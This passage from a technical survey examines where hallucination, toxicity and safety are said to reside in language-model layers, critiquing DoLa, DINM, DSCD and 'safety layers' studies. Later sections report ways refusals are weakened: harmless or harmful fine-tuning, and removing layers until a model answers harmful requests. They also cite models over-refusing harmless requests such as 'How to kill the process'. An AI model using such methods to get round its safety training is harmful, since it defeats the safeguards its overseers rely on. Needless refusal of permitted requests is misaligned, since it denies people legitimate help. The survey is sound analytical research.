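| StrategyQA, multi-step reasoning | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

Most scores improved, and the largest gain was on MC2 for every model size except 33B. The 7B model did not improve in mathematics, and the 33B model scored lower on MC1. Chuang and colleagues attribute that drop to the metric, which fluctuates more because it gives no partial credit.

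The 33B model's written answers were also true less often with DoLa, although its combined score rose by 17 points. The model replied "I have no comment" to 38% of the questions with ordinary decoding and 8% with DoLa, so much of its improvement came from attempting an answer. For example, its response to a question about the effects of red shoes changed from a refusal to a claim that they make it more difficult to hide, which the judge marked as informative but false.

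DoLa reduced the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium (335 million parameters) on FACTOR from 41.0% to 22.2% for news and from 31.6% to 20.9% for Wikipedia. Guessing would give 25%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that such a small model has learned too few facts for the differences between its layers to be useful.

### Later replications

Sakai and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice tests in 2026. LLaMA-7B again improved on MC2, from 40.4% to 56.5%, but the gain was 16 points instead of 23. LLaMA-33B now improved on MC1, from 30.4% to 32.0%. On the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, LLaMA-65B dropped from 72.1% to 70.4%. Sakai and colleagues ran the two largest models with weights stored at lower precision, which may explain some of these differences.

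Newer models also improved in their tests. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.6% to 35.6% on MC1 and from 63.9% to 67.4% on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR. The MC1 score of the instruction-tuned version had barely changed in the *PruneCD* experiments. With DoLa, the FACTOR scores of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, fell from 52.4% to 40.4% on Wikipedia and from 67.7% to 46.5% on news.

In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the widest retest on written answers. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both TruthfulQA and LongFact, a test in which the model writes long replies and the judge extracts and checks each factual claim.

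| Model | TruthfulQA, true and informative | LongFact, share of claims that are true | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 → 40.8 | 84.7 → 85.2 | 67.8 → 69.2 | 56.0 → 56.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.1 → 48.4 | 84.2 → 83.5 | 69.6 → 67.4 | 60.1 → 57.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.9 → 51.8 | 84.9 → 85.2 | 73.5 → 71.0 | 53.2 → 51.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1 → 41.8 | 83.8 → 83.7 | 74.8 → 73.5 | 82.1 → 81.2 |

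The gains on TruthfulQA remain in three of the four models, but the share of true claims in long replies, measured on LongFact, changed by less than one percentage point in every case. The LongFact result matters more because it is closer to what a user means by hallucination. Even on TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B's answers were true only 5 points more often but informative 21 points more often.

Results on reasoning tasks have mostly turned negative. Zhang and colleagues think contrasting at every token disturbs simple steps. In their example, DoLa starts calculating in the first sentence of a mathematics answer, where the model only needed to restate the problem. Their runs used the Hugging Face implementation, whose missing normalisation step may have made the contrast layers less informative than in the original code.

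### How much the multiple-choice score explains

Half of DoLa's 23-point MC2 gain on LLaMA-7B came from omitting its final softmax, a normalisation step. Chuang and colleagues left it out only for the TruthfulQA multiple-choice test, because the results were better without it. LLaMA-7B's MC2 was 52.2% with the softmax and 63.8% without. MC1 hardly changed, at 31.9% with it and 32.2% without.

Leaving out the softmax can favour longer answers. Without it, an answer of $n$ tokens gets the sum of its log-ratios. If the contrast layer is uniform over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and every token passes the cut-off, this sum is

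$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{q_N(x_i)}{1/V} = \log P_N(\text{answer}) + n \log V,$$

where $P_N(\text{answer})$ is the answer's ordinary probability. LLaMA has 32,000 tokens, so each additional token adds 10.4 to the score. Suppose a four-token answer has a log-probability of −8 and a six-token answer has −14. Ordinary scoring prefers the short answer by a factor of about 400. With the uniform contrast layer, the scores become 33.5 and 48.2, and the long answer takes practically all the probability. A flat contrast layer cannot change which word greedy decoding writes, but it can reverse the order of the options in this test.

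This would raise MC2 only if the true options tend to be longer than the false ones, which would need to be checked. But it fits another of DoLa's results. LLaMA-7B still reached an MC2 of 61.7% when Chuang and colleagues contrasted only with the embedding layer, and this variant kept roughly nine tenths of the gain in the larger models too. So most of the improvement attributed to removing a layer's plausible guesses can come from contrasting with a layer that has not processed the question.

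DoLa also brings models of very different ability to nearly the same MC2. The four LLaMA models differed by 9 points with ordinary decoding and by less than 3 with DoLa. *LayerCake* (2025) reports DoLa scores in the same range, 63.3% for Llama-2-13B and 64.6% for Llama-3-8B. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Sakai and colleagues' attention-based selection rules gave almost exactly the same MC2 as DoLa's, though one of them did better in LLaMA-7B. If the gain depended on finding the layer with the false guess, it should vary more with the model and the layer.

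### How much the cut-off explains

Contrastive decoding has been re-examined most critically in models that describe images. There, the weaker prediction comes from running the same model on a damaged input, such as a noisy image, and the aim is to stop the model from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) applied the plausibility cut-off without the contrast and matched several contrastive methods when tokens were sampled. The cut-off removes unlikely tokens, so sampling behaves more like greedy decoding, which can reduce errors by itself.

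In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the contrast term with random noise of similar size, kept the cut-off, and found that caption scores stayed the same or improved. For questions about whether an object is present, they also tested whether the contrast pushed harder against wrong "yes" answers than against right ones. For the method that adds noise to the image, the probability that it pushed harder against a wrong "yes" than a right one was 0.523, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Two other methods reached 0.639 and 0.691, but whether the answer was a hallucination explained less than 3% of the variation in their corrections.

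*CONCOR* (2026) agrees that the cut-off can improve scores even when the contrast is no better, but it also finds that one method, AvisC, recognised more of the objects that were present and falsely reported fewer that were absent. A general change in caution would not easily explain both improvements.

The same objection applies only partly to DoLa. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for the written TruthfulQA answers, StrategyQA and GSM8K. The top token always passes the cut-off, so the cut-off alone cannot change a greedy answer. Those gains must come from the contrast or from the repetition penalty that DoLa adds. The penalty could explain the gains on the reasoning tests, where it improved DoLa's scores but lowered those of ordinary decoding. In multiple-choice tests the cut-off can matter, because it greatly lowers the score of any option that contains an excluded token.

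DoLa's nearest equivalent to the noise test is a run with randomly chosen contrast layers. On the news part of FACTOR, LLaMA-13B scored 61.1% with ordinary decoding, 53.8% with random layers and 62.5% with DoLa. Random layers also made the 33B and 65B models worse than ordinary decoding, but improved the 7B model slightly. So the choice of layer matters. But a random choice will sometimes pick a layer whose prediction is close to the final one, and subtracting that prediction removes most of the information about which plausible word is best. The greatest-divergence rule may help simply because it avoids such layers.

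### Where truthful information peaks

*Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) reports results on TruthfulQA for probes of Llama-7B, which are classifiers that each read the hidden state at one layer and predict whether an answer is desirable. The error rates were lowest at layers 11 to 14, in the middle of the model and just below the range from which DoLa selects on this test. These layers are earlier than expected if facts enter late, since true and false answers should then be easiest to tell apart in the upper layers.

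Bendre and colleagues found something similar in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images. A probe could detect from layer 8 whether an object was in the picture. A second probe could detect the model's wrong "yes" by layer 12, so the model gave a false answer even though its hidden states held the information needed for a true one. Probes can extract information that the model never uses, and judging a finished answer is a different task from producing one. Still, both results suggest that the upper layers partly convert existing information into words, which would also make a correct token's probability rise late.

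In some cases the upper layers make the answer worse. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, asked models to classify a new item after showing them worked examples with either correct or systematically wrong labels. They then applied early exit at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with either kind of example. After a "critical layer", it kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones.

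When the examples in the prompt were wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had an average accuracy of 37.4%. Halawi and colleagues raised this to 47.7% by removing everything after layer 16, which lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points when the examples were correct. In Llama-2-7B, the prediction at layer 19 was more accurate than the final one on all 14 datasets. Halawi and colleagues traced much of the loss in accuracy to attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, that copy false labels from earlier in the prompt. Switching off only the late attention heads in GPT-J raised accuracy to 47.6%, while switching off only the late feed-forward blocks raised it to 38.0%.

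Subtracting an inner layer is harmful in this situation. Suppose layer 16 gives the right label a probability of 0.6 and the wrong label 0.4, and the final layer reverses them. The ratios of final to inner probability are 0.67 for the right label and 1.5 for the wrong one, so the contrast raises the wrong label from 0.6 to 0.69. The further the late layers shift toward the wrong label, the more DoLa amplifies the error. Halawi and colleagues studied classification with misleading examples, not ordinary factual questions, and their results with correct examples agree with DoLa's premise that the final layer holds the most factual prediction. But a safety method has to cope with misleading prompts, where that premise is least secure.

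### A selection rule rather than a place

*Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* applies DoLa to FLAN-T5, in which an encoder processes the prompt and a decoder generates the reply. Every decoder layer attends to the encoder's output, so the decoder's prediction can change abruptly at any depth. The paper applies the output head to the decoder layers and tests whether the models follow checkable instructions. With DoLa, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 22.9% in the smallest model, fell from 26.4% to 23.0% in the next, stayed at about 27% in the third and fell from 28.8% to 25.3% in the largest.

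In one example, the reply had to contain the word "lacking". The word ranked 192nd among all tokens at layer 2, 5,585th at layer 8, 180th at layer 22 and fifth at layer 24, the final layer. DoLa moved it to first place. In another example, the model had to write a blog post that ended with a specified sentence. Ordinary decoding produced only that sentence, which satisfied the test. With DoLa, the model wrote a more natural post but left the sentence out. The inner and final layers both favoured the required ending, so DoLa's subtraction gave it no advantage.

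The "lacking" example also shows how much the selected layer can vary. The JSD from the final layer grew from 0.0016 at layer 2 to 0.0266 at layer 22, so the most divergent layer was the one nearest the top. In LLaMA-7B, the most divergent layer is usually the embedding when the token is an ordinary word and an upper layer when it is a name. When the candidates include only the upper half of that model, the rule mostly picks the lowest candidate. Choosing the most divergent layer is also a poor way to find the best contrast. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B reached an MC2 of 68.3% when layer 30 was always subtracted, compared with 63.8% when the most divergent layer was chosen at each token.

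"Hallucination layer" therefore refers to whichever layer the selection rule picks, which depends on the word, the model and the permitted candidates. To show that the term also identifies a distinct part of the network, researchers would have to find layers whose predictions are false more often than the final layer's, and show that subtracting them removes more errors than subtracting other layers that diverge just as much. Chuang and colleagues' JSD measurements test neither condition.

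## The toxic layer

The toxic layer is the layer where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe answer are furthest apart. Finding it requires an example of each kind of answer, whereas the hallucination layer depends only on the model's own predictions. The rule comes from DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), a 2024 method that edits a model's weights. Dong and colleagues used the same rule in DSCD, which does not edit the weights.

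### DINM's rule and its edit

DINM starts from an adversarial request with two answers, a safe one such as a refusal and an unsafe one that complies. The model processes both, and the method compares their hidden states after every layer:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{1,\dots,N\}} \left\| h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \right\|_2.$$

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. For example, the hidden states (3, 1) and (0, 5) are 5 apart.

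Swapping the two answers in the formula gives the same distance, so the result could equally be called the "safe layer". The distance also includes every other difference between the answers. If the refusal is two apologetic sentences and the unsafe answer is a page of instructions, they also differ in length, tone and subject.

DINM then updates the weights of the selected layer in a few training steps on that single example and leaves the other layers unchanged. It repeats the search and the edit for each new adversarial input. DSCD instead applies early exit at the toxic layer and uses the resulting prediction in its contrast.

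DINM's procedure relies on three separate claims: that toxicity is detectable at the selected layer, that this layer produces it, and that changing this layer is the best way to remove it. The distance bears directly only on detection. Since the hidden state is a running sum, the difference between the two answers is one too. Writing $d_\ell$ for the difference between the hidden states after layer $\ell$, and $g_\ell$ for the difference between what layer $\ell$ adds in the two cases,

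$$d_\ell = d_{\ell-1} + g_\ell.$$

The rule selects the layer with the largest $d_\ell$, but a layer's own contribution is $g_\ell$. Suppose four layers push the answers apart in the same direction, by 6, 3, 1 and 0.5. The distances $d_\ell$ after each layer are then 6, 9, 10 and 10.5, so the rule selects the fourth layer even though it contributed least.

### Why the distance peaks near the top

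Dong and colleagues found that the rule mostly selected layer 28 of 32 in Llama2-7b-chat, layer 31 of 32 in Mistral-7b-v0.1 and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2-7b-instruct. They suggest that deeper layers "may accumulate more toxicity".

Differences do accumulate with depth, but not only toxic ones. The squared distance changes at each layer by

$$\|d_\ell\|^2 - \|d_{\ell-1}\|^2 = \|g_\ell\|^2 + 2\, d_{\ell-1} \cdot g_\ell.$$

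If what a layer adds is unrelated to the existing difference, the last term is about zero and the distance grows. If each layer's contribution has length 1, the distance would be about 2.8 after 8 layers and 5.3 after 28. The distance shrinks only when a layer cancels enough of the earlier difference. Two harmless texts, such as a recipe and a weather report, could therefore also be furthest apart near the top layer.

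The length (norm) of the hidden states tends to grow for the same reason. Because each block normalises its input, the hidden state can become longer without overwhelming the next block. For two hidden states of equal length $r$ with an angle $\theta$ between them, the distance is

$$\|a - b\| = 2r \sin(\theta/2).$$

Suppose the hidden states for the two answers have length 10 at layer 8 and are 60 degrees apart, so the distance between them is 10. At layer 28 they have length 60 and are 20 degrees apart, so the distance is 20.8. The rule would choose layer 28, even though the hidden states point in more similar directions there. Dividing the distance by the length gives 1.0 at layer 8 and 0.35 at layer 28, so the rule would choose layer 8 instead. The normalised figure is arguably more relevant, since the later blocks mostly respond to direction.

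Growth in the distance may not explain every peak. If the distance grew all the way up, the rule would select the final layer, which is among its candidates. In Mistral and Qwen2, the peak is one layer below the top, which may be due to Hugging Face's code. For these models, the code returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation step and the others before it, so distances at the last layer are on a different scale. If Dong and colleagues used those values, growth could appear to stop one layer early. Layer 28 in Llama2-7b-chat is four layers below the top and would need a further explanation.

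Two controls could show how much of the result is due to toxicity. One is to divide every distance by the norm of the hidden states and see whether the peak moves. The other is to repeat the measurement with pairs of harmless answers. The best pairs would be a refusal and a helpful reply to the same harmless request, because they differ in tone and length about as much as DINM's pairs do. If the distance for harmless pairs also peaks at layer 28, the peak's position is not evidence of toxicity specifically. If the distance between safe and unsafe answers, divided by the distance for harmless pairs, still peaks there, the name "toxic layer" would have some support. The second control is more informative, because dividing by the norm removes the effect of growth in the hidden states but not the differences in tone and subject.

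Dong and colleagues report neither control. Their main evidence that the toxic layer contains harmful knowledge is that using it alone as the contrast layer raised Llama2-7b-chat's average defence success rate by 4.2 percentage points. But using only the hallucination layer, which was selected without any unsafe answer, raised the rate by 2.5 points. They didn't test a randomly chosen layer.

### Tracing toxic words to early layers

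Causal tracing changes a model's hidden states to test which ones affect its output. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) applied it to the 48-layer GPT2-XL in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*. They used 1,298 sentence openings that a classifier rated mostly harmless but that the model tended to continue with toxic text.

For each opening, they identified the phrase with the highest toxicity score and ran the model three times. The first run was normal, and they recorded every hidden state and the probability of the toxic next word. In the next run they added random noise to the embeddings of the phrase, to disrupt the information that led to the toxic word. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one hidden state from the normal run. The indirect effect of that hidden state is the amount of probability it recovers:

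$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{toxic word}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{toxic word}).$$

If the toxic word has a probability of 0.4 in the normal run, 0.1 with noise and 0.3 after restoring one hidden state, the indirect effect is 0.2, or two thirds of what the noise removed. For most prompts, Das and colleagues found the largest average effects in the first six layers. They conclude that the early feed-forward blocks store "toxic memories".

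This is almost at the opposite end of the stack from DINM's toxic layer, but the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Das and colleagues studied offensive wording in an older model that only continues text, while DINM compares answers to adversarial requests, where the fault is often harmful compliance. Causal tracing also locates where information from a phrase in the prompt begins to affect the next word, which should come earlier than the point DINM locates, where two complete answers differ most.

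The tracing result also has weaknesses. In the representative example, Das and colleagues restored the feed-forward blocks ten layers at a time, so the result identifies a region rather than a single layer. The noise also enters at the embedding, and restoring an early hidden state repairs some of the damage before it spreads. Harmless completions might therefore show the same early peak. Das and colleagues did not trace any, so neither the early nor the late location has a comparison with harmless text.

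They tested whether the traced layers were the best ones to edit. They used MEMIT, which treats a feed-forward block as a store of associations and changes its weights so that a given phrase leads to a different continuation. The new continuation was either the first word of a non-toxic reply or a canned refusal. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations after each edit.

| Feed-forward layers edited | New target: first word of a non-toxic reply | New target: canned refusal |
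|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| One random layer | 58.2 | 47.5 |
| Several random layers | 45.8 | 28.6 |
| One random layer among the first 15 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 57.7 | 37.4 |
| One traced layer | 59.2 | 56.2 |
| Several traced layers | 57.4 | 53.4 |

Editing several random layers reduced toxicity far more than editing the traced ones. Das and colleagues point out that earlier work on factual knowledge also found that causal tracing failed to identify the best layers to edit. But the random edits also damaged the text. In one example, the edited model repeatedly wrote "provocative prompts", which a classifier is unlikely to mark as toxic. The percentages alone therefore can't show that random layers are the better choice.

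Das and colleagues also tried deleting the association by training the model to give the toxic word a lower probability, without specifying a replacement. On about 100 prompts, 22.3% of continuations were still toxic when they edited the traced layers, compared with 19.4% when they edited random early layers. An automatic judge rated the traced version slightly more coherent, at 3.82 against 3.69. Tracing gave only a slightly better compromise between toxicity and coherence here, and Das and colleagues did not test whether the edits carried over to other prompts.

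### Where toxicity is easiest to detect

In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate toxic from harmless text using the output of each layer, and compared them with single neurons. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

Toxicity was only weakly detectable in these experiments, and whole layers gave a better signal than single neurons. On English Wikipedia comments, single neurons averaged 55% and whole layers 63%. On posts from a Chinese forum, the figures were 57% and 61%. In Llama-3.1, only 7% of neurons exceeded 55% on the English comments.

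In models that generate text, detection worked best at 60 to 80 per cent of the depth, or about layers 19 to 26 in a 32-layer model. Relative to model depth, this range is earlier than all three of DSCD's toxic layers. One would expect this if hidden states kept growing after the point where toxic and harmless texts were easiest to tell apart. The comparison is rough because Shaik and colleagues used other models and classified comments written by people rather than a model's answers.

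A linear probe can help remove toxicity without being good at detecting it. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) trained one on the last hidden states of GPT-2 Large. The probe scores a text by taking the dot product of its hidden state with a learned vector, so the vector gives a "toxic direction". The probe classified 91% of comments correctly, but about 90.4% of the comments in the dataset are non-toxic. If the test set had the same proportions, always answering "non-toxic" would have been almost as accurate. Subtracting this vector from the hidden state still reduced the average toxicity score of the model's continuations from 0.415 to 0.224.

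### Attention or feed-forward blocks

Locating a layer doesn't settle which part of it produces the toxic text. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, attribute the process mainly to attention. They ran GPT-2 Large on the same text with two different introductions, one announcing a toxic text and the other a polite one. For each attention head, they took the difference between its outputs at the last token:

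$$\Delta v = v_{\text{toxic introduction}} - v_{\text{polite introduction}}.$$

They then ran the model on the original text and subtracted a scaled version of this difference from each head's output. The share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 38.2% to 17.5%. For toxic prompts, it fell from 84.2% to 62.5%.

Leong and colleagues' pairs are better matched than DINM's, because the text after the introduction is identical. They also compare what each head adds, not the running sum. But in their set-up, only attention can carry information from the introduction to the last token, since feed-forward blocks cannot. The results show that changing attention can reduce toxicity, but not that attention produces it without such an introduction. Leong and colleagues also assume that a longer difference vector means more toxicity, and correct the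 heads with longer vectors more strongly. This has the same weakness as DINM's rule, because the length may reflect something other than toxicity.

Other work locates toxic directions in the feed-forward weights. A feed-forward block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in its weights:

$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_i m_i(h)\, v_i.$$

The input determines each coefficient $m_i$, but the vectors $v_i$ stay the same. Applying the output head to a vector shows which tokens that vector makes more likely. If $u_x$ is the output head's vector for token $x$, the term $m_i v_i$ adds about $m_i\,(u_x \cdot v_i)$ to that token's logit, ignoring normalisation and the later layers. A vector that favours insults can therefore be in the weights but have almost no effect while its coefficient is near zero.

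In 2024, Lee and colleagues searched GPT-2's weights for vectors similar to a toxicity probe. Das and colleagues cite this work as evidence that detoxification methods such as further training often suppress toxic output without changing the parameters behind it. If so, the weights that can produce toxic words in a safety-trained model may be in one layer, while the changes that normally keep them inactive may be in another. "The toxic layer" could then mean at least two things, and a distance between hidden states doesn't distinguish between them.

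### Removing toxicity at the output

A method can remove toxic words at the end of the stack without knowing where they come from. Cho and colleagues subtract a toxic direction $w$ from the last layer's hidden state. Leaving aside any normalisation after this step, the effect on the logits is

$$W_U(h - \alpha w) = W_U h - \alpha W_U w,$$

where $W_U$ is the output head's matrix and α sets the strength. The last term doesn't depend on $h$, so the subtraction works like a fixed list of penalties and bonuses for tokens.

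Cho and colleagues trained five such directions, for insults, identity-based hate, obscenity, threats and other toxic content. At each step, the method uses the direction most similar to the current hidden states, or none if all the similarities are negative. This reduced average toxicity to 0.089, compared with 0.224 for the single direction. Before they added a training penalty on overlap, the cosine similarity was 0.76 between the directions for insults and obscenity, but only 0.18 between those for threats and obscenity. A single "toxic layer" may therefore combine several kinds of toxicity that arise in different places in the model.

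The words associated with the threat direction include "kill" and "stabbing", but those associated with the identity-based hate direction include "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT". Subtracting the identity-based hate direction makes the model less likely to mention these groups, even in a harmless sentence.

Shaik and colleagues change the output head itself. They decompose its matrix as

$$W_U = U \Sigma V^\top.$$

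Each column of $V$ is a direction in the hidden state, the matching column of $U$ gives the pattern of logits it produces, and the number $\sigma_i$ in $\Sigma$ sets its strength. The method finds the directions that are more active before toxic words than before non-toxic ones, and multiplies their strengths by a factor below 1. Suppose one direction adds 6 to the logit of an insult. Halving its strength lowers the logit by 3, which makes the insult about 20 times less likely relative to a word that the direction doesn't affect.

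The share of toxic continuations fell from 11.1% to 4.7% in LLaMA-2, from 9.9% to 4.7% in Mistral and from 9.7% to 3.2% in Falcon. Shaik and colleagues argue that the model keeps its ability to recognise toxicity because detecting and generating it use different directions. Their edit can't confirm this explanation because it comes after the last layer, so the hidden states for a given text stay the same whether or not the two abilities share directions.

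In GPT-2 XL, the edit reduced toxicity only from 8.8% to 8.0%. Das and colleagues traced toxicity in this model to the first six layers. However, Cho and colleagues found that subtracting directions at the last layer worked well in GPT-2 Large, a smaller model from the same family, which suggests that toxicity does not have to be removed early.

DSCD also acts at the output, so layer 28 doesn't have to produce the toxicity, but its prediction must favour unsafe words more strongly than the final layer's does. A large distance between two finished answers doesn't establish this. During decoding, the layer processes whatever the model has written so far. If the model is about to refuse, layer 28 may already favour the refusal, and subtracting its prediction would then make the refusal less likely.

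## The safety layer

"Safety layer" has at least three meanings. In DSCD, it is the layer whose prediction diverges most from the toxic layer's. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the plural for a run of middle layers where a safety-trained model begins to represent harmful and harmless requests differently. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the layers whose removal most often makes a model comply with harmful requests. All three groups studied a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, but their definitions do not select the same layers in it.

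### The layer least like the toxic layer

DSCD's rule is

$$S = \arg\max_{k \in \mathcal{K}} \mathrm{JSD}(q_T, q_k),$$

where $q_T$ is the toxic layer's next-token distribution and $\mathcal{K}$ contains every layer between the embedding and the final layer. Dong and colleagues reason that the ideal safety layer should differ from the toxic layer as much as possible. The rule runs at every token, so the safety layer can change from word to word, while the toxic layer stays the same for a whole sequence.

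The definition of the safety layer doesn't refer to safe content. Suppose the toxic layer gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.3. One candidate layer gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and a second puts all its probability on unrelated words. The JSD from the toxic layer is 0.19 bits for the first candidate and 1 bit for the second. The rule selects the layer with the largest JSD, so it picks the second candidate, even though that layer gives no probability to "Sorry", the word that would begin a refusal.

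In Llama2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b-v0.1, Dong and colleagues found the safety layer mostly among the shallow layers, and the hallucination layer mostly at the embedding. In Qwen2-7b-instruct, both were in deep layers. They attribute the difference to a "dynamic gating mechanism" in Qwen2, which they think makes the predictions of its deeper layers differ more. But Llama-2 and Mistral also have gated feed-forward blocks, so gating alone would not distinguish Qwen2 from them.

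The safety layer may be shallow in the other two models for a simpler reason. Their toxic layers are close to the top. If predictions there resemble the final one, the layer least like the toxic layer will usually also be least like the final layer, which makes it the hallucination layer. The main remaining difference between the two rules is that only the hallucination rule can choose the embedding. Dong and colleagues report that the safety and hallucination layers can coincide, in which case the same prediction can count as safe under one rule and hallucinated under the other.

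### Where harmful and harmless requests separate

Li and colleagues looked for safety layers without using early exit. They placed each request in the middle of a fixed template, so every prompt ended with the same token, a colon. Before the first layer, the hidden state at that position is identical for all requests, so any later difference must come from information that attention has brought in from the request. After the final layer, the hidden state at that position determines the first word of the answer.

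They used 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests and drew 500 random pairs of each kind: two harmless requests, two harmful ones, or one of each. For every pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two hidden states at each layer. Two harmless requests also differ, because they concern different subjects, so Li and colleagues measured how much further apart a harmless and a harmful request were:

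$$\Delta_k = \mathrm{avg}\left[\angle(v_n^k, v_m^k) - \angle(v_n^k, v_{n'}^k)\right].$$

Here $v^k$ is the hidden state after layer $k$, $n$ and $n'$ are harmless requests, $m$ is a harmful one, and $\angle$ is the angle between two vectors. If the hidden states of two harmless requests are 30 degrees apart and those of a harmless and a harmful request are 50 degrees apart, the gap is 20 degrees. Unlike DINM's search for the toxic layer, this comparison subtracts the ordinary difference between texts and does not depend on the lengths of the hidden state vectors.

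Li and colleagues tested four safety-trained models. In each, the gap was almost zero in the first layers, widened quickly in the middle and then levelled off. Pairs of harmful requests showed no marked differences at any layer, which fits the nearly identical refusals these models give. Three of the models have a published base version from before safety training, and none of these versions showed a noticeable gap. Li and colleagues conclude that safety training creates the safety layers.

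The gap gives only an approximate range, so Li and colleagues located the boundaries with a second experiment. They multiplied the weights of a range of layers by a factor α slightly above 1, which strengthens what those layers add to the hidden state, and checked whether the model refused more often. Harmful requests were a poor test because the models already refused almost all of them. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scaling layers 7 to 12 by 1.2 reduced the number of harmful requests the model would answer from 29 to 9, and scaling layers 6 to 12 gave the same result. They therefore counted refusals of 721 harmless requests that contained dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "How to kill the process". They moved the upper boundary until the number of refusals peaked, then did the same with the lower boundary.

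Without scaling, Llama2-7b-chat refused 169 of these requests. With α at 1.15, refusals peaked at 237 for layers 9 to 14, which set the upper boundary at 14. Extending the range down to layer 6 raised refusals to 297, but adding layer 5 reduced them to 189. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to dilution, since an irrelevant layer reduces the share of safety-related weights in the scaled range. Dilution seems too weak to explain a drop of 108 from one extra layer, because the other nine layers are still scaled just as strongly. Scaling layer 5 more likely reduces refusals by changing the input to the layers above it. The lower boundary therefore marks where extending the range stops increasing refusals, which need not be where the model begins to detect harm.

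The factor has to stay close to 1. At 1.5, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a question about killing time with repetitive nonsense, but at 1.05, the number of refusals hardly varied with the range. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, Li and colleagues found the same range whether they weakened the layers with a factor of 0.8 or strengthened them with a factor of 1.2. This is good evidence that the range does not depend on the direction of scaling.

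### What freezing the layers preserves

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmless examples of financial and general conversation, then measured the percentage of 520 harmful requests that it did not refuse. The table gives the results with all layers trainable and with different groups of layers frozen (their weights kept fixed during training). Layers are numbered from 0.

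| Model | Safety layers | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Layers below them frozen | Layers above them frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) | 6–12 | 5.8 | 44.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Llama2-7b-chat (32 layers) | 6–14 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 13.7 |
| Gemma-2b-it (18 layers) | 6–11 | 3.3 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Phi-3-mini (32 layers) | 11–15 | 0.8 | 40.0 | 7.1 | 34.0 | 35.1 |

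Freezing the safety layers preserved most refusals in all four models. The protection depended on which weights were frozen, not only on how many. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing the 7 safety layers gave a great deal of protection, while freezing the 19 layers above them gave little. When Li and colleagues froze the same proportion of weights in scattered neurons that earlier research had linked to safety, the model still answered 43.7% of the harmful requests. Freezing the safety layers had little effect on the model's ability. It scored 65.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with those layers frozen and 64.9% with nothing frozen.

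Freezing worked less well when the training data contained harmful examples. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b-chat on 1,000 harmless examples mixed with harmful ones. With 50 harmful examples, the model answered 7.9% of harmful requests when its safety layers were frozen and 26.0% when they were not. With 200, the figures were 68.3% and 93.5%. The layers that remain trainable can evidently learn to comply regardless of the safety layers' output. The safety layers may therefore be necessary for refusal, but they do not produce it by themselves.

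### Removing layers and editing them

For each harmful request that a model would normally refuse, Zhao and colleagues removed one or more consecutive layers, up to half of the model, until it gave a harmful answer. They counted how often each layer was in the removed section and called the most frequent ones safety layers. These were layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2 and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. Almost none of the later layers contributed to refusals.

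Li and colleagues write that the two sets of layers for Llama-2 "differ entirely", although layer 6 belongs to both. The difference probably reflects the methods. Removing an early layer deprives all later layers of its output, so it can disable recognition that happens in those later layers. A separate comparison by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. They changed prompts step by step to get closely matched harmless and harmful versions. The hidden states for all types of prompt were very similar up to layer 10, and those for harmless and harmful prompts differed strongly only from layer 11 onwards.

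The position also seems to depend on how a model was trained, as well as its architecture. To compare several defences, *DELMAN* (2025) reimplemented Zhao and colleagues' method from their description and recommendations. It edited layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2 but layers 9 to 11 in Vicuna-7B, a chat model from the same family.

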